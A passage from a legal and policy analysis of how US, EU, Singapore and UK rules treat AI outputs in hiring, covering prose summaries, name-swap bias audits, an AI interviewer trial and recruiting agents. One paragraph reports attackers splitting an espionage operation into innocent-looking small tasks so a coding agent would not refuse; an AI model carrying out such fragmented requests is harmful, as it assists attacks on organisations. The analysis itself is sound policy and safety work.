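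The second step conflates rules about how media is made with rules about what it says. A duty to mark every synthetic image applies equally to a landscape and a political cartoon, so it depends on how the image was made, not on its message. The Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule is not necessarily about content just because an official has to read a sign to apply it. But Colorado's limits on romantic messages to minors do depend on what the messages mean. California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election deepfakes, also depended on meaning. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025, having noted earlier that the law's required label for parodies would fill the whole screen of one plaintiff's video.

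### Replies from conduct and disclosure

States can also reply that they are regulating conduct rather than speech. The Supreme Court has said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and has treated that as an incidental effect of a law about hiring. A similar argument would protect much of Colorado's law on automated decisions, since rejecting an applicant is an act. The America First Policy Institute similarly argues that a government may restrict a digital product if it may restrict the physical equivalent. This argument is less convincing for a companion chatbot, because conversation is nearly all the product does.

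Courts have disagreed about similar arguments over social media. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the trade group NetChoice had not shown that algorithmic feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. But a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against harmful designs and algorithms because it restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

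The argument that a rule merely requires disclosure is stronger for labels and chatbot notices. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to include plain, uncontroversial facts in their advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" is such a fact, although a court would have to decide whether the doctrine extends from advertisements to chatbot conversations. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects to chatbot laws that include such reminders. Its objection is more persuasive for a label on a novelist's book than for a notice on a commercial service that imitates a person. A hidden mark is even easier to defend because it leaves the visible message unchanged.

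xAI has so far failed to win an injunction in either of its other challenges to state AI laws. A judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that xAI appealed. In September 2026 another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to images of people. That trigger depends entirely on output and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. However, AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not consider whether its free-speech argument was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed that decision too.

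The Colorado case has produced no ruling on speech either. The Justice Department joined xAI's side in April, but it relied on equal protection. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*. Its original complaint challenged a duty to prevent discriminatory results, which xAI said would force it to redesign Grok. The replacement law mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, so xAI would have to argue that requiring it to disclose facts about a decision is itself an unconstitutional burden on speech.

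## Free text that carries a judgment about a person

A rule that requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine applies to everything the chatbot writes. But a law about hiring or lending decisions has to separate text that judges a person from text that only describes one, and a single word can turn a description into a judgment.

Suppose an employer's software uses a language model to write a short summary of each application for the hiring manager. One applicant for a post as payroll manager has six years' experience in payroll, has led a team since 2024, and did not work for 14 months before that. The post requires five years' experience. The model could write any of these summaries:

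- **Neutral:** "She has six years' experience in payroll and has led a team since 2024. She did not work for 14 months before that. The post requires five years' experience."
- **Faintly negative:** "She meets the minimum requirement for experience, though she has led a team only since 2024. Her career includes an unexplained gap of 14 months."
- **Recommending:** "Her six years in payroll and her experience of leading a team make her a strong candidate. The manager should interview her."

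Every fact in the faintly negative summary is true. The judgment comes from the words "minimum", "only" and "unexplained", and a manager with 200 summaries to read would probably follow that judgment.

| Is it a... | Neutral | Faintly negative | Recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| score? | no | no | no |
| classification? | no | only if "meets the minimum" is a category | arguably, because of "strong candidate" |
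| recommendation? | no | not openly | yes |
| inference? | probably not | probably | yes |

A law that lists scores, classifications and recommendations, as New York City's does in defining "simplified output", probably covers a summary that recommends an applicant but may miss one that is only faintly negative. A vendor could exploit this by replacing scores with adjectives. If the software describes the best quarter of applicants as "outstanding" and the rest as "strong", "capable" or "adequate", a manager will soon learn to read the words as a four-point scale. A regulator who found the vendor's instructions to the model could call this a classification. But even without such instructions, a model may choose warmer words for applicants it would rate highly, and then the regulator would have no written scale to find.

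Even a neutral summary requires the model to choose which facts to include. If an application contains 20 facts and the summary has room for three, the model can make 1,140 different selections, all of them accurate. One summary might mention a gap in the applicant's career and another a prize she won, and neither would contain an opinion.

### Exclusions for summaries and chatbots

All three summaries could fall within Colorado's definition of ADMT, whose list of outputs ends with "other information". But the Colorado General Assembly excluded some summaries in two ways. The first exclusion removes from the definition any tool used "solely" for jobs such as summarising, organising or translating information so that a person can review "administrative processing". Under the second, a summarising tool can be ADMT, but its use is not a consequential decision unless the tool produces a score,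 recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome.

An employer would rather rely on the first exclusion, because it does not mention inferences. The employer could say it bought the tool only to summarise applications. The best reply is that a tool that also gives an opinion is not "solely" summarising. It is also unclear whether "administrative processing" includes choosing whom to hire or only the paperwork around it.

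The Colorado Department of Law's proposed definition of an "other inference" covers any opinion or characterisation. It would include "strong candidate", but "unexplained gap" is harder to classify. If the résumé gives no reason for the gap, "unexplained" is literally accurate, but it also invites suspicion. The Department wrote the definition for its presumption of influence, and it restated the exclusion for summarising tools without explaining whether a summary that contains an opinion still qualifies for it.

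The distinction between fact and opinion also affects what an applicant can do after a rejection. Colorado law lets her correct wrong personal data, such as the length of the gap, but does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

A separate exclusion covers chatbots that answer consumers' questions, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them "to be used in a consequential decision" and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. A recruiter who pastes a résumé into such a chatbot breaks that policy, but whether the exclusion still applies depends on whose intention counts. If only the developer's counts, the law doesn't cover the chatbot and the employer owes the applicant no notice, so the employer benefits from breaking the policy. If the recruiter's counts too, the exclusion no longer applies once she uses the chatbot to screen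 people.

The wider reading fits the text better because the statute refers to intention "by a person", not by the developer. Developers don't need the narrower reading for protection, since the law requires them to supply documentation only if they offered or configured the product for such decisions.

### Preparatory tasks and profiling in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk classification depends first on its purpose. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so software that writes any of the three summaries is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider cannot avoid this classification simply by requiring a human to make the decision.

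Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. In the Commission's view, a preparatory tool may supply general information, such as the rules that apply to a case, but not "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". The summary that makes a recommendation is therefore not preparatory, and the faintly negative one probably isn't either.

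The neutral summary has a better claim to exemption, since the Act lists turning unstructured documents into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission would not exempt a tool that labels material "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding, and its example of software that sorts visa files is exempt only if the software doesn't hide any documents. A summary that keeps three facts and leaves out 17 in effect labels the 17 less useful, so even the neutral summary might not qualify.

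The exemption for improving completed work can give different results for the same words, depending on who wrote them first. If the manager writes "she meets the minimum requirement, though..." and asks a model to correct the grammar, the judgment is the manager's and the tool may be exempt. If the model writes the sentence first, the tool is probably not exempt.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work. The Commission says it always includes some prediction, assessment or judgment. Listing someone's jobs and dates would not be profiling, but giving an opinion on whether their experience is good enough probably would be.

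However, classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the provider assesses this itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a provider relying on an exemption must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system. A provider that instructs its model to report only facts could sincerely describe the system as a neutral summariser, but testing would be needed to show whether the model follows the instruction.

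The draft guidelines close one loophole. If a summarising model feeds its text to another model that scores applicants, the Commission would treat the two as a single system, so the provider could not exempt the summarising model by selling it separately.

### Changing only the name

An auditor can't calculate an average of paragraphs, but can have someone rate them. The usual method has five steps:

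1. Take a set of résumés and make copies that differ only in the applicant's name, choosing names that suggest a particular sex or race.
2. Have the tool write a summary of each copy.
3. Remove names and pronouns from the summaries, so that the raters can't tell which group each belongs to.
4. Have people or another model rate every summary on a fixed scale.
5. Compare the ratings between groups, and between copies of the same résumé.

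Suppose an auditor does this with five résumés. Raters score each summary from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more would earn an interview. The auditor runs the tool again on the copies with a man's name to see how much the result varies for the same application.

| Résumé | Man's name | Woman's name | Man's name, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
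| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first run, both groups average 6 and each gets three interviews, so the impact ratio is 1 and New York City's audit would find nothing wrong. But changing the name changed the outcome for résumés 2 and 3. The outcome for résumé 3 also changed in the second run, although the name stayed the same, so the name may not have caused the difference for that résumé.

Five résumés are far too few to distinguish the effect of a name from random variation. Even 1,000 may not be enough. If changing the name altered 90 outcomes and rerunning the tool with the same name altered 70, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

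### What audits have found

In an early audit of this kind, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and had eight language models rate them. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Other studies from the same period found disparities in the opposite direction, so a result for one task and one model is weak evidence about another.

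The researchers also asked each model for a prose summary of the applicant's qualifications, mainly because writing one first can improve the ratings. Their main analysis used only the overall 1-to-5 hiring rating. The summary was harder to measure, and in a real school district it might have been the part a head teacher read.

The largest of these audits, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), examined the prose itself. It used 1,073 artificial résumés, built from official descriptions of 232 jobs and paired with real job advertisements. Each résumé had eight versions with different names. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences and a final sentence about how well the applicant suited the job.

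Changing the name altered the average length of a summary by less than one word, and the average positivity of its language by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also stayed largely the same. The final sentence differed in a minority of cases, mostly with the three open-weight models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, changing the name altered that sentence little more than running the model again with the same name did.

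The researchers then had two models act as employers and score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They measured how often a change of name would move someone across a pass mark of 6. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs in which one version passes and the other fails is

k(8 − k) / 28

For example, if six versions pass and two fail, the share is 12/28, or 43%. The figures below are averages over 5,000 sets of summaries that Google's Gemma model wrote.

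| What the judging model read | Pairs with different outcomes, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Pairs with different outcomes, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| the résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| only the final sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| the whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, which included names, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the final sentence, that pattern disappeared, probably in part because the sentence did not contain the name. But individual scores became less stable, without consistently favoring any group. Nghiem and colleagues point out that an ordinary fairness audit would miss this instability because such audits compare groups.

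The table's results for whole summaries are less worrying. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, fewer outcomes changed with whole summaries than with résumés. But in the tenth of cases where the final sentence varied most between names, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the judges read whole summaries, compared with 7.2% when they read résumés.

Much of the instability also has little to do with names. Where a new name changed the final sentence a lot, rerunning the tool with the same name did too in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. An employer could therefore find many of the unstable cases cheaply by generating every summary twice and having a person read the application when the two differ. This would help applicants who lose out by chance, whom discrimination law mostly does not protect.

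The models in this audit were small or are now old, and no recruiters took part. A recruiter might ignore a change of wording that moves a model's score by two points.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reversed the method by asking models to invent names for people in various occupations. It reports that the models rarely gave female names to orthopaedic surgeons but mostly gave them to obstetricians and gynaecologists. In an Indian setting, the models used surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are historically disadvantaged groups, less often than others. This approach suits training materials and sample candidate profiles, where there is no real applicant whose name an auditor could change.

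### Where the method fails

Whether a difference appears depends on the scale used. *Bias in the Tails* found no difference between names in positivity, but large differences in "agency", meaning how far a sentence presents someone as taking charge. In one example, the model wrote that an applicant had "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" when the same applicant had a Black man's name. The software that measured agency scored the sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. Many managers would see little difference between them, so the score may exaggerate the effect. Software could just as easily miss a phrase that managers in a particular trade understand as a warning.

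An auditor who changes only the names also cannot detect bias that works through other parts of an application. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men have a gap in their careers, and a model writes "unexplained gap" about all 25. Four times as many women as men receive the phrase. But changing the name on a résumé doesn't remove the gap, so the auditor finds no difference.

Similarly, when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the differences in ratings between groups barely changed, and software could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from what remained. An auditor can compare the texts that real applicants receive. This would reveal the 20 women and 5 men, but the auditor would then have to work out whether the groups differ in relevant qualifications.

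Style is another such clue. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a system treats applications alike when they say the same thing in different styles. An auditor could rewrite a résumé in plainer English, keep every fact, and compare the summaries. This is harder than changing a name, because someone has to confirm that the rewriting didn't change any facts.

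An employer can also choose what to test. If an auditor examines only the factual sentences, a tool like those in *Bias in the Tails* will look stable, because most of the variation is in the sentence that gives an opinion. A tool can also pass every test of this kind and still be wrong about everyone, because the tests only check whether it treats two names alike.

### An interviewer that gives no opinion

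An AI system can affect a decision without writing anything about the applicant. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent that only conducts interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 67,056 applications to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, the AI agent interviewed those in the second, and applicants in the third chose between the two.

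The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. It did not score anyone. After each interview, the applicant took a standard test, and a human recruiter reviewed both before deciding whether to make an offer.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Offers | 3,904 (9.73%) | 1,179 (8.70%) |

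Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers, while 36% had predicted fewer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. Given the choice, 78% of applicants preferred the AI, although 5% of those it interviewed ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine.

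The likely explanation is that the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Recruiters gave higher marks to the AI's interviews, but relied on them less and on the language test more. The result needs repeating elsewhere because the jobs were all entry-level, one recruitment firm ran the hiring for its clients, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at that firm after the study.

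An AI interviewer is an awkward case for a trigger based on output, because it produces questions rather than scores, recommendations or opinions. New York City's rule also excludes transcription, so the record of the interview would not bring the system under that law. Colorado's "other information" might include the record, but a transcript contains no inference by the software, so the presumption of influence would probably not apply.

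Yet the experiment is better evidence of influence than most employers will ever have. About 97 of every 1,000 applicants received offers after an AI interview, compared with 87 of every 1,000 after a human one. But Colorado's test applies to one decision at a time, and nobody can tell which ten people got offers because of the AI. In the EU, a provider might argue that asking questions is preparatory work. According to the AI Act's preamble, the possible impact of such work on the later assessment should be very low, which is hard to reconcile with a 12% rise in offers.

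Influence can be harmless, and in this case more people got jobs and kept them. Fewer applicants surveyed in the AI group also reported gender discrimination, at 3.3% compared with 6%. But a worse interviewer could do damage in the same way, for instance by asking women about career gaps more often than it asks men. An auditor could look for this by counting the follow-up questions women and men receive.

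Interview software can also write a report after the interview, which raises the problem of the three summaries again. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that AI interview reports may be especially informative in technical hiring for people early in their careers, whose résumés contain little information. These applicants also have the least other evidence to counter a badly worded sentence in the report.

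### Ways to bring prose within the law

The simplest fix is to add prose to the list of outputs. Wang and colleagues note that legislators have been adding "content" to definitions of AI for this purpose. In a hiring law, this would stop vendors from avoiding regulation by replacing scores with adjectives. But it would also cover job advertisements and interview invitations, unless the law applied only to text that affects a decision about someone.

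Colorado's experience suggests that a longer list mostly moves the difficulty to the exclusions. After adding "other information", the legislature excluded summaries and chatbots, and at least one of those exclusions requires someone to decide whether a text contains an inference. New York City could have auditors rate the text, or it could rely on its selection formula, which doesn't use the text. The formula is cheaper and harder to manipulate, but it doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from the manager's own preferences.

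Presuming that the summary influenced the decision deals with a manager who claims to have ignored it. But the employer must still work out which summaries contain an opinion, and the same tool may write "unexplained gap" about some applicants and nothing similar about others. An employer with 2,000 summaries probably wouldn't sort them. It might treat them all as covered, or tell the model to avoid opinions, which would help applicants as long as the model complied.

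A state could avoid the sorting by presuming that any generated text about an applicant influenced the decision if the manager read it beforehand. The employer could rebut this by showing that the software had only copied passages from the application. The rule would cover some harmless summaries, but in Colorado the employer would have to provide only a notice and sometimes an explanation or a review. The rule would be much harder to justify if each summary required an expensive audit.

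The remaining option is to ignore form. Wang and colleagues favour rules aimed at uses and impacts, and the plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely on a statute that covers communications of any kind. The EU nearly does this for hiring, but applying its exemptions still requires deciding whether a text evaluates someone. A rule that ignored form completely would resemble the lender's duty to explain a refusal. An employer with 2,000 applicants for 40 posts would then have to explain about 1,960 rejections, even if it had used no software.

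That is a heavy burden if a person has to write each one. Having a model write them is less work, but the employer would then have to test the model's reasons, as a lender would.

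## Agents whose outputs are actions

An agent can decide who gets an interview without writing a score or summary for anyone to read. Suppose the employer hiring a payroll manager stops asking software to summarise applications and instead tells an agent to find suitable people and book ten interviews by the end of the month.

The language model that runs an agent produces only text, but the output of the whole system is an action, such as sending an email, booking a room or making a payment. Some of the model's text consists of tool calls, which are lines in a fixed format that name a tool, such as the employer's email account, and supply its inputs, such as an address and a message. Ordinary software reads the line, sends the email and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes its next step. Between calls, the model usually writes notes about its plan, such as "this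 person may be overqualified", which can sit in a log that nobody reads.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. An agent that can read a calendar but not change it has a small action-space, however freely it plans. An agent that operates a computer and browser has a very large one, because it can do whatever a person could do with them.

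### A vacancy filled without a score

Suppose 900 people on a professional networking site could do the payroll job. The agent can use the site, the employer's email and calendar, and the page where the employer advertises vacancies.

| Step | What the agent does | Who loses a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Search | searches for "payroll manager" and gets 300 of the 900 profiles | 600 people who use another job title |
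| Read | opens the first 100 profiles | 200 people further down the list |
| Contact | emails 40 people | 60 people whose profiles it read |
| Schedule | offers ten weekday slots to the first people who reply | 8 of the 18 people who want an interview |
| Close | takes down the advertisement once the slots are full | anyone who would have applied later |

The agent scored none of the 868 people who lost a chance, a count that excludes the 22 who did not reply and any later applicants. The site's software decided which 100 profiles came first, perhaps by scoring them, but the agent received only the list. The contact step is the closest to what a scoring tool does, because the model judged 100 people, but each judgment shows only in whether that person got an email. The notes might mention a reason, but not necessarily the real one.

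New York City's hiring law probably covers none of this. The city's guidance excludes tools that scan profiles or invite people to apply, and the last two steps involve no prediction about anyone.

### Colorado's wording applied to each step

The Colorado General Assembly defined a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to matters such as selection for a job. Because the definition includes "action," the state need not identify a moment when the agent decided something. The law can also protect people who never applied, because it covers anyone whose opportunity in Colorado a company evaluates in such a decision. But it excludes several things that a recruiting agent does.

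| Step | Most relevant wording | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | excludes "search", with no condition | not covered, if the word includes an employer's own searches |
| Read | requires a decision or action about a person | not covered, because the agent did nothing about the other 200 |
| Contact | includes a "determination" about selection | covered |
| Schedule | excludes "routine scheduling" that does not materially influence selection | probably covered, because the slots ran out |
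| Close | excludes "workflow management" on the same condition | unclear |

The exclusion for search appears in a list with advertising, marketing, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests the legislature was thinking of search engines and online shops, not recruiters. If a court nevertheless read "search" broadly, the exclusion would exempt the step that denied the most people a chance at a job.

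The scheduling exclusion covers routine decisions "that do not materially influence" selection, "including routine scheduling", which can be read two ways. The better reading is that scheduling is excluded only when it does not materially influence selection, though an employer could argue that the legislature named scheduling because it considered scheduling harmless. Here the agent's tool calls determined who got an interview because it offered ten slots to 18 people, whereas the same calls would have excluded nobody if there had been 18 slots.

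The employer could also argue that filling a calendar is clerical work in the ordinary sense, since a separate clause provides that "clerical" uses do not count as material influence. But that reading would leave the condition on scheduling with very little meaning, so a court would probably ask how the booking affected people's chances.

The law's duties are a poor fit even for the contact step, which the law most clearly covers. The employer can give advance notice by posting it publicly near where people deal with the company, but the 60 people the agent passed over never dealt with the company. Under the duty to explain an adverse outcome, the employer might have to write to each of them to explain why it decided not to contact them. A court could avoid this by holding that the employer denied nothing to people who had not applied, but then those 60 people would get no explanation.

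### Intended purpose and the general assistant

The EU's definition of an AI system covers agents because it requires only outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a sent email does that. The heavy duties depend on the system's intended purpose. A product sold as a recruiting agent is easy to classify. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission treats recruitment as starting when an employer looks for potential applicants. It lists software that finds candidates across online platforms as high-risk, so the search step counts even before anyone has applied.

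The Commission would exempt a tool that only schedules interviews or only acknowledges applications by email. It would not exempt either tool as part of a recruiting agent, because it assesses linked components by their joint effect on a decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. Assessing components together avoids the need to decide whether a particular booking was routine, which would be necessary in Colorado.

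The draft is inconsistent about how broadly this principle applies. One paragraph applies it to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. Another denies the exemptions to anything that is part of an agentic system, which, read literally, would include a recruitment calendar that an agent used only to send reminders. Functions that are "genuinely separable" can still qualify for the exemptions, but an agent's tools are useful mainly because the agent can combine them.

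Yew and colleagues expect vendors to try to escape the Act's definition by adding what they call a human veneer. A vendor has a person approve each step, then argues that the system lacks the autonomy the definition requires. For the recruiting agent, the veneer could be a clerk who clicked "send" 40 times. The argument is weak in this case because the agent chose the 40 names unaided. The clerk also wouldn't change the agent's risk classification, because the Commission holds that human involvement cannot alter what a system is for.

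Many employers could give the same instruction to a general assistant whose provider has never mentioned recruitment. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission proposes to treat even unmentioned high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements showed the assistant hiring people.

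This closes an obvious loophole but fits the Act awkwardly, because the Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and the Commission now uses foreseeability as evidence of intention. The draft would also make many general assistants high-risk unless their providers ruled out hiring, lending and every other listed use in all their materials. *Intentionality Unlocked*, from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), calls the draft's scope much broader than expected. The consultation was due to close on 23 July (DLA Piper, 2026), and EPD expects the final version by the end of the year, so this part could still change.

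If the provider clearly rules out recruitment, responsibility can pass to the employer. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which are the heaviest in the Act. A firm with 12 employees might do this by typing one sentence, though it isn't clear whether that is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this question.

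### Many small outputs that decide the result together

An influence test applied to one output at a time can miss the combined effect of many. Suppose an agent applies five filters in turn: job title, current employment, distance from the office, speed of reply and availability on weekdays. Applied alone to everyone in the pool, each filter would keep 90% of the women and 95% of the men. For any one filter, the women's impact ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, well above the four-fifths mark. If the filters work independently of each other, the figures for all five together are:

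women who remain = 0.90^5 = 59.0%

men who remain = 0.95^5 = 77.4%

impact ratio = 59.0 ÷ 77.4 = 0.76

The ratio is still 0.81 after four filters and falls below 0.8 only after the fifth, although the fifth is no harsher than the others.

Small samples make the pattern even harder to detect. If 90 of 100 women and 95 of 100 men pass the first filter, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so an auditor would have little reason to object. After five such filters, about 59 women and 77 men remain, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

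The filters may not be independent, which would change the result. If all five reject the same people, perhaps because each one penalises a career break, then 90% of women and 95% of men pass and the ratio stays at 0.95. If nobody fails more than one filter, 50% of women and 75% of men pass and the ratio is 0.67. Five separate audits, each testing one filter on the whole pool, would produce the same figures in all three cases. An auditor can distinguish the cases only by following people through the whole process.

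The Commission's draft directly addresses the filters' combined effect, because its test is whether "joint outputs" materially influence a decision. Colorado's statute refers to "an ADMT output" that is more than a trivial factor, so an employer could argue that each filter is trivial on its own. But the state's general rules for reading statutes treat the singular as including the plural, which would let a court consider the filters together. New York City's test is the least suited to the problem. If the city treated the filters as separate criteria of equal weight, none would outweigh the others, and the law would cover none of them.

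Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised the Texas bill for covering the small choices that come before a decision. The five filters are the best argument for covering those choices, but they don't justify an impact assessment of each one. An agent may make thousands of such choices in a week, and their combined effect would show in a single comparison of who entered the process with who got an interview.

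Errors also accumulate across steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99^50), if its errors are independent. IMDA warns that one early mistake can also affect later steps, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders the wrong quantity of goods. If the recruiting agent misread "five years' experience" as "fifteen", it could carry out every later step correctly and still contact the wrong people, and an inspector who looked only at the emails would find nothing wrong.

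### Abilities that arrive after the measurement

Compute thresholds and capability triggers don't require regulators to decide what counts as an output, but they measure the model, and much of what an agent can do comes from outside it. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the UK data protection regulator's view that how agentic a model is can vary significantly with the tools around it. A model without tools can draft a message to a payroll manager. With an email account it can send 40 such messages, and with a memory that lasts between sessions it can follow them up the next week, but neither addition increases the compute used in training.

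Evaluators can test a model with tools attached, but a customer may attach others later. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, even before anyone varies the instructions or permissions. The EU can consider a model's tools when it decides whether to designate the model as a systemic risk, but this helps much less with tools a customer adds than with those the developer supplies.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 leading and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 assisting, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90% on an internal test of research tasks. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic has since replaced both models, but the result shows how much ability a customer can gain by spending more to run existing models. IMDA adds that agents working together can behave in ways that nobody could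 predict by testing each one separately.

Dividing up a task can also defeat tests based on single requests. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80–90% of the work, partly by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They had created the accumulation problem deliberately. A test of whether the model would refuse to attack a company's network would not show whether it would refuse each of the smaller requests.

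These examples weaken the case for compute and capability triggers, but the triggers are still useful. A team of weak models may still be weaker than one strong model, and a developer has to secure its weights before anyone can steal them. But a measurement made before release is a poor guide to an agent that an employer assembles a year later, so the duties for that agent need a different trigger.

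### What official bodies have proposed

Singapore's framework focuses mainly on permissions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and no more access than the person who authorises it has. It prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, because a model may not follow instructions. Each agent should also have its own identity, traceable to a responsible person or department. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

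IMDA also calls for human approval of actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted internal IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
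| 60% | password resets | act alone, with regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | diagnosing a failed connection between systems | propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | security changes | nothing |

This triage sorts actions by their consequences, not by the form of the output. An agent could write the same line of text to reset a password or to change a security setting, but the company would treat the two actions differently.

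In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an early report on AI agents that creates no new duties. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes its central point, that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Existing law adds safeguards when an organisation makes a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the ICO expects agents to make more such decisions. It also warns organisations against defining their purposes for using personal data too broadly to allow for general-purpose agents. An employer that gave its purpose as "helping staff with their work" would therefore be in difficulty under data protection law, as would a provider that promised an assistant for everything under the Commission's draft.

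The employer cannot always carry this responsibility alone, since it may have bought the model, the agent software and the tools from different companies. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* concludes that suppliers may have to build in controls beforehand, because end users cannot always manage the risks. Employers also may not know which rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a separate report on hiring. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it found that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

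The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026. Its early work concerns security and how an agent proves its identity and authority, so it resembles Singapore's rules on permissions more than a law about hiring. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Body | Status | Where the duties mainly attach |
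|---|---|---|
| European Commission | draft, non-binding reading of a binding law | the provider, according to the purpose of the linked system; sometimes the deployer |
| IMDA | voluntary | permissions, certain actions and the deployer |
| ICO | early views on binding law | the organisation that uses or supplies the agent |
| NIST | voluntary standards in preparation | identity and permissions |

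Permissions are an attractive trigger for regulation because an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong. An agent's settings show whether it can send email, but someone would have to argue that an email influenced a hiring decision. Permissions are a poor guide to unfairness in hiring, however. The recruiting agent needed only ordinary access to a website, an inbox, a calendar and a vacancy page, and it used all of this access as the employer intended.

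Requiring approval for actions leaves a different gap, because an omission produces no request for approval. IMDA lists sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions, so a manager might have to approve the agent's 40 emails. She would see 40 reasonable names and approve them, but most of the 868 people lost their chance because of something the agent did not do. IMDA also suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it starts. That would work better here, because a manager who saw that the agent would search for only one job title could add the others.

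## What can be checked from outputs alone

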